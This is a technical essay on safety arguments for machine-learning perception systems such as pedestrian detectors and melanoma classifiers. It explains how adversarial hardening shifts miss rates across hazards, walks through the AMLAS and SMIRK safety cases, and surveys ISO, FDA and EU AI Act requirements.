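A detector also has to draw its box in the right place. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows that intersection over union, the usual test of a box, can rate a dangerous box above a safe one. A box that covers 60% of a pedestrian and nothing else scores 0.6 and passes the usual threshold of 0.5, although the car may treat the space the rest of the person occupies as free road. A box that contains the whole pedestrian but is 1.5 times too wide and 1.5 times too tall scores 0.44 and fails, although a car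 that stays out of that box can't hit the person. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

Their remedy needs no retraining. They measure how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow to cover its pedestrian, then enlarge every box by the largest factors they found, which in their example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

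Cheng and colleagues then used theorem-proving software to check the argument that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian. The argument rested on two claims, that the training data faithfully represent the road and that the enlarged boxes cover every label in those data. The proof failed because these claims were not enough, even if both were certain. It succeeded after they added a third claim, that the labels cover the pedestrians, and a simple rule about one box containing another. They acknowledge that the claim about the training data is extremely strong, because it assumes that the detector behaves on the road exactly as it did in training.

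A team that hardens the detector would have to measure the enlargement factors again, because hardening can change where the boxes fall. Enlarging boxes also doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, and it makes the car brake more often for people who aren't in its path.

### From a target to a miss rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car also has a radar that can trigger the brakes without the camera. The calculation starts from the harm and works back to the camera model:

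1. The target is at most one harmful event per million hours of driving.
2. The car has to brake for a person 0.01 times per hour, which makes 10,000 encounters in a million hours.
3. The radar fails in 1 of 100 encounters.
4. A harmful event happens when the camera model misses the person and the radar fails too.

If *m* is the share of encounters in which the model misses the person, then

$$\underbrace{0.01}_{\text{encounters per hour}} \times\; m \;\times \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{radar fails}} \;\le\; 10^{-6} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \le 0.01$$

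The model may miss at most 1% of encounters, and showing that it meets this limit takes at least 299 encounters without a miss. A baseline that misses 0.8% meets the requirement and results in 0.8 harmful events per million hours. If hardening raises the miss rate to 2.4%, harmful events triple to 2.4 per million hours.

The team could keep the hardened model if something else in the system improved. A radar that failed in only 1 of 240 encounters would bring the rate back to the target, and so would a rule that kept the car off streets with many pedestrians.

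This calculation covers ordinary driving, but models are hardened because someone may tamper with what the camera sees. Suppose the baseline misses 60% of people in attacked encounters and the hardened model misses 20%. The hardened model misses fewer people overall only if attacks affect more than about 1 encounter in 26. If they affect fewer than about 1 in 300, the baseline meets the 1% limit. The hardened model can't meet it at any attack frequency, because it misses 2.4% of people even without attacks. However, it is much harder to estimate how often attacks will happen than how often it will rain, since attackers can choose when and where to strike.

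### Dividing a target among components

Dong and colleagues describe how to find a target for each part of a real system, which has more parts than a camera and a radar. A team examines the data that pass between components, using guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to identify possible deviations, their causes and their consequences. The team links each cause to its consequence through a chain of events. In the example of an underwater inspection robot, a misclassified object causes an error in path planning, which brings the robot too close to the equipment it is inspecting.

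The team then combines the chains in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which failures together produce the harm. If two independent failures must both occur, their probabilities multiply, as with the camera and the radar. If either is enough, the probabilities roughly add. The team tries different failure probabilities for the components until it finds a practical combination that keeps the probability of harm tolerable.

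The method still needs a target for the harm itself. For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues suggest matching human divers and remote operators, but they don't set a number because nobody has collected enough data on how often people fail at the task.

They also hardened the object detectors of the underwater robot and of a small ground vehicle, and they published average precision for every class on test data. These are the results for the ground vehicle, on a scale from 0 to 100:

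| Traffic sign | Baseline | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Cycle | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Park | 98.2 | 82.1 |
| Stop | 99.5 | 79.1 |
| One way | 99.0 | 52.0 |
| Mean | 98.8 | 80.1 |

The signs had almost equal scores before hardening, so those scores could not be used to predict which would drop. A vehicle that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, and one that misses a one-way sign may meet traffic head-on, so the two losses affect different hazards. For the underwater robot, the mean fell from 91.7 to 85.4, and the largest loss was on the docking cage, from 91.1 to 71.5. Safe docking is one of the properties that Dong and colleagues require of a mission. These scores can't be used directly in a fault tree, because average precision is not the probability of missing a sign in an encounter, but they show which branches need a new test.

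### When the camera and the radar fail together

The 1% limit assumes that the radar is no more likely to fail when the camera model misses someone, which may well be false. The table below uses invented figures that keep the average rates of 0.8% and 1% but make both components worse at night.

| | Share of encounters | Camera model misses | Radar fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
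| Night | 10% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 0.242% |
| All | 100% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.026% |

If the camera model and the radar failed independently, both would fail in 0.008% of encounters. They actually fail together more than three times as often, so the baseline causes 2.6 harmful events per million hours instead of 0.8. The calculation should use the radar's failure rate in the encounters that the camera model misses, which is 3.25% here. This lowers the limit on the model's misses from 1% to about 0.3%.

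Hardening makes this more difficult to judge, because the effect depends on which people the model newly misses. If the miss rate rises to 2.4%, the car causes 3.4 harmful events per million hours if all the additional misses happen by day, and 11.4 if they all happen at night. The team therefore needs the hardened model's miss rate separately for each condition that also affects the radar. A second camera would be a worse safeguard than the radar if the team hardened its network in the same way, since different networks tend to have the same weak classes.

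*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) builds this dependence into a model of a self-driving car. The driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves, fails at least as often after a perception failure as after a correct detection. But perception failures were rare, so safety depended almost entirely on how often the policy failed after a correct detection. After hardening, an engineer should check that perception failures are still rare before relying on that result.

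### From an encounter to a single image

The 1% limit applies to whole encounters, but teams usually test models on single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a single-image requirement from an encounter-level one for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the warning to malfunction once in 1,000 flight hours, because the consequences are minor. A fault tree divides up this allowance, and the sign detector may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

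The detector has 12 images in which to find the sign. The physical situation leaves little time, because a plane taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 more while braking. If detection starts at 85 metres, about 1.2 seconds remain. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of missing it altogether is the chance of 7 or more misses:

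$$\Pr(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

Pai finds that *p* = 0.124 just meets the limit, and sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The detector therefore needs a recall of at least 90% on single images. The formula gives these results for other miss rates:

| Miss rate per image | Signs missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 12.4% | 2 |
| 15% | 6.7 |
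| 20% | 39 |

Doubling the miss rate per image from 10% to 20% multiplies the number of missed signs by nearly 80. The rule of 6 in 12 that makes a modest detector very reliable also makes the system sensitive to changes in the detector. Hardening raised clean error on CIFAR-10 by factors of 1.8 to 3.6, and similar increases in the miss rate here would greatly increase the number of missed signs.

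Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not independent. In the worst case the detector gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, so a recall of 90% means missing 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. Pai argues that the formula is still good enough for setting requirements, though not for showing that a detector meets them. That argument is reasonable only if the team keeps the limit of 2 in 10,000 as a separate requirement, as Pai does, and tests it on complete approaches to signs. The test would take about 15,000 approaches without a miss.

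Pai assumes that nobody has altered the images and leaves robustness for later work, but suggests dividing the permitted error between failures caused by unusual or altered inputs and all others. This division would suit a hardened detector well, because hardening tends to reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other, and the requirement would limit their total.

### When errors in single images do no harm

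An error in one image often has no effect on what the car does. In Burton's account of how harm arises, limited training data or a poor design leaves the model with a weakness, certain inputs trigger an error, later processing fails to correct it, and the system acts unsafely. Later processing can correct the error by checking whether an object could plausibly have vanished between two frames, or by comparing camera and radar data. Errors in scattered frames are easier to filter out than errors in consecutive frames, and false alarms are often easier to filter out than misses.

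Burton lists adversarial training as a measure against misses caused by small changes to the input. The same analysis lists poor generalisation as a separate cause of misses, with balanced training data as the measure against it. A team that uses adversarial training has therefore dealt with one cause of misses and needs to check whether it has made the other worse.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how well later processing compensates for missed detections by simulating a complete driving system under published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. On average the attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames, yet the simulated car never crossed the stop line at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, had always confirmed the sign before the car reached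 the last point at which it could brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to target the whole driving system, violations became common.

This is good evidence that an error rate per frame can badly overstate the danger, but two features of the experiment may have made the car look safer than it was. The simulator dropped detections at random, at a rate that depended on the distance to the sign, so long streaks of misses were rarer than they would be if one bad view affected many frames in a row. Each attack was also tested in only 30 runs, 10 at each speed. If the true violation rate were 5%, 30 runs would still show no violations about one time in five.

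The error rate per frame can also understate the danger. Suppose two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 5% of the frames that contain one. The first misses isolated frames spread across all pedestrians, and a tracker fills the gaps. The second misses 1 pedestrian in 20 completely, and a tracker cannot follow someone the detector never found. If adversarial training turned the first kind of detector into the second, recall per frame would not change.

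*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to calculate the effect of a classifier's errors on the whole system. The method combines the classifier's confusion matrix with the car's controller in a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and computes the probability that the car meets a formal safety requirement. The paper's example involves a pedestrian on the sidewalk. An engineer could compare this probability for the baseline and hardened models by using each one's confusion matrix. But a confusion matrix doesn't record whether misses occur one after another, so the comparison would still need data from complete encounters.

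### Melanoma triage

In a skin clinic, the hazard is that a patient with cancer goes home untreated. If a classifier labels a melanoma as another skin cancer, the patient still gets a biopsy, so the hazard arises only when the classifier labels a cancer as harmless. A false positive leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 patients have a melanoma, and that the clinic tells everyone it sends home to return if the mole changes, but 1 in 5 patients with a missed melanoma still go untreated. If the clinic accepts at most 2 untreated melanomas per 10,000 patients, the classifier may miss at most 5% of melanomas, because 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2. A baseline classifier with a sensitivity of 96% leaves 1.6 melanomas untreated. If adversarial training lowers the sensitivity to 90%, the number rises to 4.

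The independence assumption is doubtful here too. Melanomas that the classifier misses may also look harmless to the patient, who then has less reason to come back. If the safeguard fails for half of the missed cases, the limit drops to 2%, and the baseline no longer meets it.

The clinic could lower the hardened classifier's threshold to bring its sensitivity back to 96%. If this raises the share of healthy patients it sends for a biopsy from 15% to 30%, unnecessary biopsies increase from 1,470 to 2,940 per 10,000 patients. The change prevents 2.4 untreated melanomas per 10,000 patients, with about 600 extra biopsies for each one prevented. Doctors and patients should decide whether that is acceptable.

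## Arranging the evidence hazard by hazard

A clinic that sets a limit on missed melanomas, or a carmaker that sets one on missed pedestrians, still has to show that its model meets the limit. Adversarial training can improve one test result for a hazard and worsen another, so it helps to keep all the results for each hazard together.

### AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a way to build the safety argument for a machine-learning component while developing it. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, present the method as a journal article. It has six stages:

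1. Scoping: the team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet, allowing for other safeguards such as a radar or a human supervisor.
2. Requirements: it turns these into properties that a tester can measure.
3. Data: it specifies what the data must contain and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: it trains candidate models, tests them and records why it chose one.
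5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: the team installs the model, tests the whole system and monitors it in use.

Each stage ends with part of the safety argument, drawn as a diagram in which narrower claims support broader ones, and evidence such as test results supports the narrowest.

Hawkins and colleagues insist that the requirements concern the outputs that the hazard analysis found to be safety-related, so a general performance score isn't enough. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph, for example, is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph. In another of their examples, a driving model must reach a minimum accuracy on each of ten classes. Training produces five models that do, but each does better on a different class. The team has to decide which classes matter most, and the answer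 may differ between town and countryside.

A minimum accuracy for each class would catch many of the losses that adversarial training causes. These losses are harder to see in the standard AMLAS diagram, which puts performance requirements in one branch and robustness requirements in another. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so for pedestrians the gain would appear in one branch and the loss in the other. An argument that splits by hazard first shows the two together.

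### SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and the complete safety case for its machine-learning component. SMIRK's radar looks for objects ahead. If the car would reach an object in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects images that don't resemble the training data. The operating conditions are deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

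The team identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something else, which they call ghost braking. The model has one requirement for each. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds away, and it must reject objects that don't resemble the training data. Numerical targets make these testable:

- The model may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
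- It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it may miss the pedestrian in no more than one image.

These targets do not come from a tolerable rate of collisions. The accompanying target of 93% accuracy within 80 metres comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable in their own tests, but this is a weaker justification than calculating the target from the harm.

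Their simulator generated 4,928 scenarios with eight different people, and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They put different people in each data set, so the verification tests used people the network had never seen: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. A separate company ran those tests.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. The anomaly detector is essential to that result, because the network alone produced too many false detections. Adding the detector cut them from 330 to 23 within 80 metres. But it also rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians whom the network had recognised, all of them within 50 metres. The published counts show who those pedestrians were:

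| Person in the verification data | Images | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. Most misses of the child occurred beyond 80 metres, where a child fills only a few pixels. Within 50 metres, the complete component missed 3.4% of pedestrian images, well inside the 7% limit, but it missed about 9% of those showing the construction worker. The 9% is an estimate that assumes he appears in as many nearby images as the child does, which is reasonable because the simulator ran the same scenarios for every person.

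Under SMIRK's own requirements, the model must identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. A separate claim for construction workers would probably have failed. The anomaly detector differs from adversarial training but had a similar side effect. It reduced one hazard and increased another, and an average over pedestrians hid which of them faced the greater risk.

Two other results would also need attention. The component missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view, although the test set contains only 1,031 such images. It also missed two or more images in 2.3% of five-image sequences. The target allows at most 1%, but the results tables use a limit of 3%, so the component passes only the looser limit. Nobody should drive a real car with SMIRK, as Borg and colleagues say themselves. Readers can find these problems only because they published so much, and few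 safety cases are open enough to check in this way.

### If someone hardened SMIRK

SMIRK's safety case leaves out attackers because ISO 21448, the car-safety standard it follows, excludes them. A team that hardened the network would first have to add attackers to the case by specifying what they could change, adding a requirement for recall under that attack, and reassessing both hazards, since an attacker could hide a pedestrian or make one appear.

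The team would then have to redo much of the work on the model:

- Borg and colleagues chose the network's confidence threshold, 0.448, to keep false detections within the limit on the development data. A hardened network gives different confidence scores, so it needs a new threshold.
- The anomaly detector examines the part of the image inside the network's box. If hardening moves or resizes the boxes, the detector receives different inputs, and its own threshold needs checking too.
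- The internal and independent tests would have to run again for every group of pedestrians, along with the tests of the whole system.

The hazard analysis would need only the additions about attackers, and the operating conditions and simulated scenarios could stay the same. The verification data are more of a problem, because the developers can now see which people the component misses and could train a new version to do well on exactly those people. The simulator had only eight people, and the team has used them all, so a valid repeat of the independent test would need new ones.

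### Splitting the top claim

The top claim of a per-hazard argument might be that the car is acceptably safe to drive itself on certain roads in daylight. It rests on one claim for each hazard, such as failing to brake for a person or braking for nothing, and on a claim that the list of hazards is complete enough. Without the completeness claim, the others don't support the top one. It resembles the missing step that Cheng and colleagues found when they tried to prove their argument about pedestrian boxes.

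Giving each hazard its own branch of the safety argument can produce too many claims to manage. SMIRK, with two hazards and one pedestrian on an empty road, already needed 34 separate documents and data sets. But the split follows hazards, not the model's classes, so a single branch can cover pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, and classes that play no part in any hazard need no branch. The branches can also share test data, since one run of the model over a large set of recordings gives results for many hazards. Most of the extra work is in collecting enough examples of each dangerous case. A team that relies on an average avoids this work but doesn't find out how the model performs in those cases.

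The objection that the worst hazard may be one nobody listed is harder to answer, because no method guarantees a complete list. Under ISO 21448, developers should look for unknown dangerous scenarios as well as test known ones, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend using the analysis of a model's errors to update the hazard analysis. The images that the baseline got right and the hardened model gets wrong are an unusually good source for this error analysis. The team should look at all of them, including those in classes with no branch, because a new type of mistake may be the first sign of a missing hazard.

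### A complete branch for pedestrians

The following branch is for a hypothetical car that also has a radar. The requirement that at most 1% of encounters be missed comes from the calculation that started with a tolerable rate of harm.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to brake for a person in its path |
| Requirement | The model misses at most 1% of encounters, including attacked ones |
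| Model version | Detector 4.2, with its confidence threshold and camera settings |
| Clean recall | 8 misses in 1,500 encounters: 99.5%, with a lower bound of 99.0% |
| Robust recall | 100 misses in 500 encounters: 80%, with a lower bound of 77% |
| Stated attack | Changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel, found by 50-step PGD aimed at the objectness score |
| False alarms | 3 needless brakings in 8,000 hours, so at most 0.97 per 1,000 hours, against a limit of 1 |
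| Operating conditions | Daylight, no snow, up to 50 km/h |
| Comparison with baseline | Version 4.1 missed 6 of the same 1,500 encounters; version 4.2 newly misses 5 and newly finds 3 |
| Monitoring | Count the times the radar triggers braking for a person whom the camera model did not report |

The lower bounds are at 95% confidence, and the team fixed the 1,500 clean encounters and the 8 permitted misses before testing.

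The version entry has to cover more than the network's parameters, because the confidence threshold and the normalisation statistics also affect recall.

The attack also needs a precise description. Dong and colleagues argue that it is more useful to know what share of the possible changes to an image would fool a model than whether any of them would, because every practical system has some tolerable risk. The share is a sensible measure for random disturbances such as sensor noise. It is much less informative against an attacker who searches for the worst change, since one successful change may be enough. The evidence in this branch is therefore the result of a search.

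The requirement covers attacked encounters, so the branch also needs a claim about how common they are. Suppose the team can defend a figure of at most 1 in 1,000. Using the upper bounds on both miss rates, 0.96% without an attack and 23% with one, the total is

$$0.999\times 0.96\% + 0.001\times 23\% \approx 0.98\%$$

which is just inside the limit.

Hardening raised robust recall from 40% in version 4.1, the baseline, to 80% in version 4.2. But if 1 encounter in 1,000 is attacked, the measured rates imply that version 4.2 misses more encounters overall, 0.55% compared with 0.46%. The benefit comes if attacks are more common than the team expects. On the measured rates, version 4.1 stays within the limit until attacks affect about 1 encounter in 100, and version 4.2 does so until about 1 in 42. Whether that margin justifies a slightly higher miss rate in ordinary driving is a judgment, and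 this branch sets out the tradeoff for the people making it.

The 1% limit also rests on the assumption that the radar fails in at most 1% of the encounters that the camera model misses. This assumption is probably the weakest part of the branch. Proving it directly would take 299 missed encounters with no radar failure, and at the measured miss rate the team would need about 56,000 ordinary encounters to collect them. The team could instead stage encounters like the ones the model missed, perhaps with dummies in dark clothing or people half hidden behind parked vans, and test the radar on those.

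Some groups at risk, such as wheelchair users, will appear too rarely for a useful test. Hawkins and colleagues accept that some data are impracticable to collect, such as recordings of children running in front of fast cars, and require a written justification for the gap. A justification alone doesn't show that the model meets the limit. The team could add staged encounters, or lower the car's top speed so that it has more time to react. If it does neither, it should leave the claim for wheelchair users open and say so.

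Monitoring can show whether the test encounters resembled those on the road. If a person appears in the car's path 0.01 times per hour, a fleet driving 100,000 hours will have about 1,000 encounters, and at the measured miss rate the camera model would miss about 5 of them. The team might investigate if it counts 10 or more misses. The count would get that high almost every time if the miss rate had risen to 2%, but only about 1 time in 20, by chance, if the rate hadn't changed. The count leaves out encounters in which the radar failed too, so the team also needs reports of collisions and of drivers braking manually.

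### Testing the whole car

Some engineers would skip most of this and test the complete car, since the hazard comes from the car as a whole. System tests do catch failures that recall can't. Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK through 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of test conditions occurred together at least once. The car started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, both of which would have counted as successes in a test of recall. In one of these, a person ran toward the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second.

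However, a system test of practical size gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with slightly varied speeds and distances, for a total of 50 runs without a missed pedestrian. Even if these were independent samples of real encounters, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. The same component had missed 22% of the partly visible pedestrians in the image tests. A safety case needs system tests to show that the car stops in time when the model works, and larger tests of the model to show how often the model fails.

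### A short branch for melanoma

In this example, the clinic that can accept a 5% miss rate for melanomas hardens its classifier because patients send photographs over the internet. As before, a melanoma counts as missed only if the classifier labels it harmless, and the numbers are invented.

Version 3.1 misses 18 of 600 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. Its sensitivity is therefore 97.0%, with a lower bound of 95.6%, which meets the requirement. The baseline, version 3.0, missed 12 of the same 600. Under a stated attack that changes each pixel by up to 2/255, sensitivity is 85% for version 3.1 and 30% for the baseline. The classifier sends 22% of healthy patients for a biopsy, up from 15%. The branch applies only to patients photographed with the phone models in the test.

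Only 40 of the 600 melanomas were on dark skin. The classifier missed none of them, but its miss rate for patients with dark skin could still be 7%, which is over the limit. Until the clinic has more cases, it could send all of these patients to a dermatologist whatever the classifier's output. It could also monitor the classifier by checking later cancer records for patients sent home on the classifier's result. That evidence would come slowly, because a missed melanoma may take months to be discovered.

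### When the evidence doesn't fit the claim

Suppose a team fills in the clean-recall entry for pedestrians with the model's average accuracy of 99.4%. A busy reviewer might accept this number because it looks better than the requirement. But if pedestrians are rare in the test images, the model could reach that average and still miss far more than 1% of them. The average supports the claim only if the model does no worse on pedestrians than on the other classes, which is often false after adversarial training.

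If the entry instead gives the correct measure, pedestrian recall, but for version 4.1, the missing premise is that version 4.2 recognises pedestrians at least as well.

Attaching confidence scores to the parts of such an argument doesn't fix it. Cheng and colleagues discuss methods that combine the confidence in each piece of evidence into one score for the conclusion. If every piece is certain, that score can be 100% even when a necessary claim is missing and the conclusion doesn't follow. They therefore treat the score as an upper bound at best.

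A reviewer can find most of these gaps by checking that each piece of evidence covers the same people or objects, model version and operating conditions as the claim, and counts the same thing. Recall per image, for instance, can't by itself support a claim about encounters. The reviewer should also compare the limit in the results with the limit in the requirement, which would have caught the difference between 1% and 3% in SMIRK.

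### Reopening every branch after security retraining

When a team retrains a model for security, it should reopen every branch that relies on the model, including branches for classes that no attack has targeted. For the sign detector that Dong and colleagues hardened, the baseline scores did not predict which signs would lose accuracy, so nobody could have picked out the branch that needed a new test.

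AMLAS supports at least part of this rule. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to follow the deployment stage, which includes the tests of the whole system, for every update to a component as well as for its first installation. Developers also need to repeat the verification stage, because the existing results are for the old model.

Reopening a branch leaves the hazard, the requirement and the evidence about brakes valid. The claim about the radar needs review because it concerns the encounters that the camera model misses, and these may have changed. For the model itself, a paired test on stored recordings is the cheapest first step because it needs no new driving.

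The paired test can also rescue evidence that the team can't repeat, such as years of road use with the baseline. Everyone whom the hardened model misses is either someone the baseline also missed or someone newly missed, so

$$m_{\text{hardened}} \;\le\; m_{\text{baseline}} + q$$

where *q* is the share of encounters that the hardened model newly misses. Suppose road records show that the baseline misses at most 0.4% of cyclists. The team replays 1,500 stored encounters with cyclists, and the hardened model newly misses none, so *q* is at most 0.2%. The hardened model then misses at most 0.6%, and the cyclist branch can close again without new road data. (If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90%. A team that wants 95% overall can use 97.5% for each, which raises the bound on *q* to 0.25%.)

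This works only if the stored encounters resemble the ones on the road. If the hardened model misses several cyclists that the earlier model detected, the bound may exceed the limit, and the team has to collect new cases or change the model. The team should also replace part of the stored set from time to time, because developers who see the same failures after every update will start tuning the model to them.

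The strongest practical objection to the rule is that it delays security fixes, leaving a car with a known weakness exposed while its engineers run tests. For most branches the delay should be short, because replaying a few thousand recordings only takes computation. Where a branch needs more than that, the manufacturer can restrict the car until testing is done, for example by disabling automatic driving in areas where an attack is likely. Installing an untested fix would replace a risk from attackers with an unknown risk to everyone the car meets.

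### What current rules ask for

The main documents on these systems mostly require developers to set and justify targets, and none sets a minimum recall for pedestrians or melanomas. They differ in how directly they mention groups or conditions.

For cars, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities fall short, such as when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. According to Borg and colleagues, who worked from an earlier draft, developers must identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, modify the system if the risk is too high, and test it again. This naturally produces separate results for conditions such as night or rain. Another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity, including attacks, so one team may harden the model while another is responsible for missed pedestrians. A rule that reopens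 every branch lets the second team see the first team's work.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car-safety standards to AI components and calls for a safety argument about them, but leaves the numerical targets to the manufacturer. UL 4600 also relies on a safety case and sets no pass mark. However, it requires evidence for every claim, so average accuracy is not enough if it doesn't support the claim about pedestrians.

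The FDA is more explicit about subgroups. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers report performance, with confidence intervals, for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, race and disease severity, and for different clinical sites and equipment. For the melanoma classifier, this would expose the shortage of cases on dark skin. A manufacturer should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. Separate FDA guidance, final since December 2024, lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a model and the tests each change must pass. A plan that allows security retraining could list the tests for every branch, which would make the reopening rule a commitment to the regulator.

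In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, so the article gives them a reason to harden a model and a duty to maintain its accuracy. It doesn't require accuracy to hold for each class. Article 13 comes closer by requiring the instructions for use to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people.

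Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles cover many medical devices. They don't apply directly to cars, but the EU is to take them into account in its vehicle rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.
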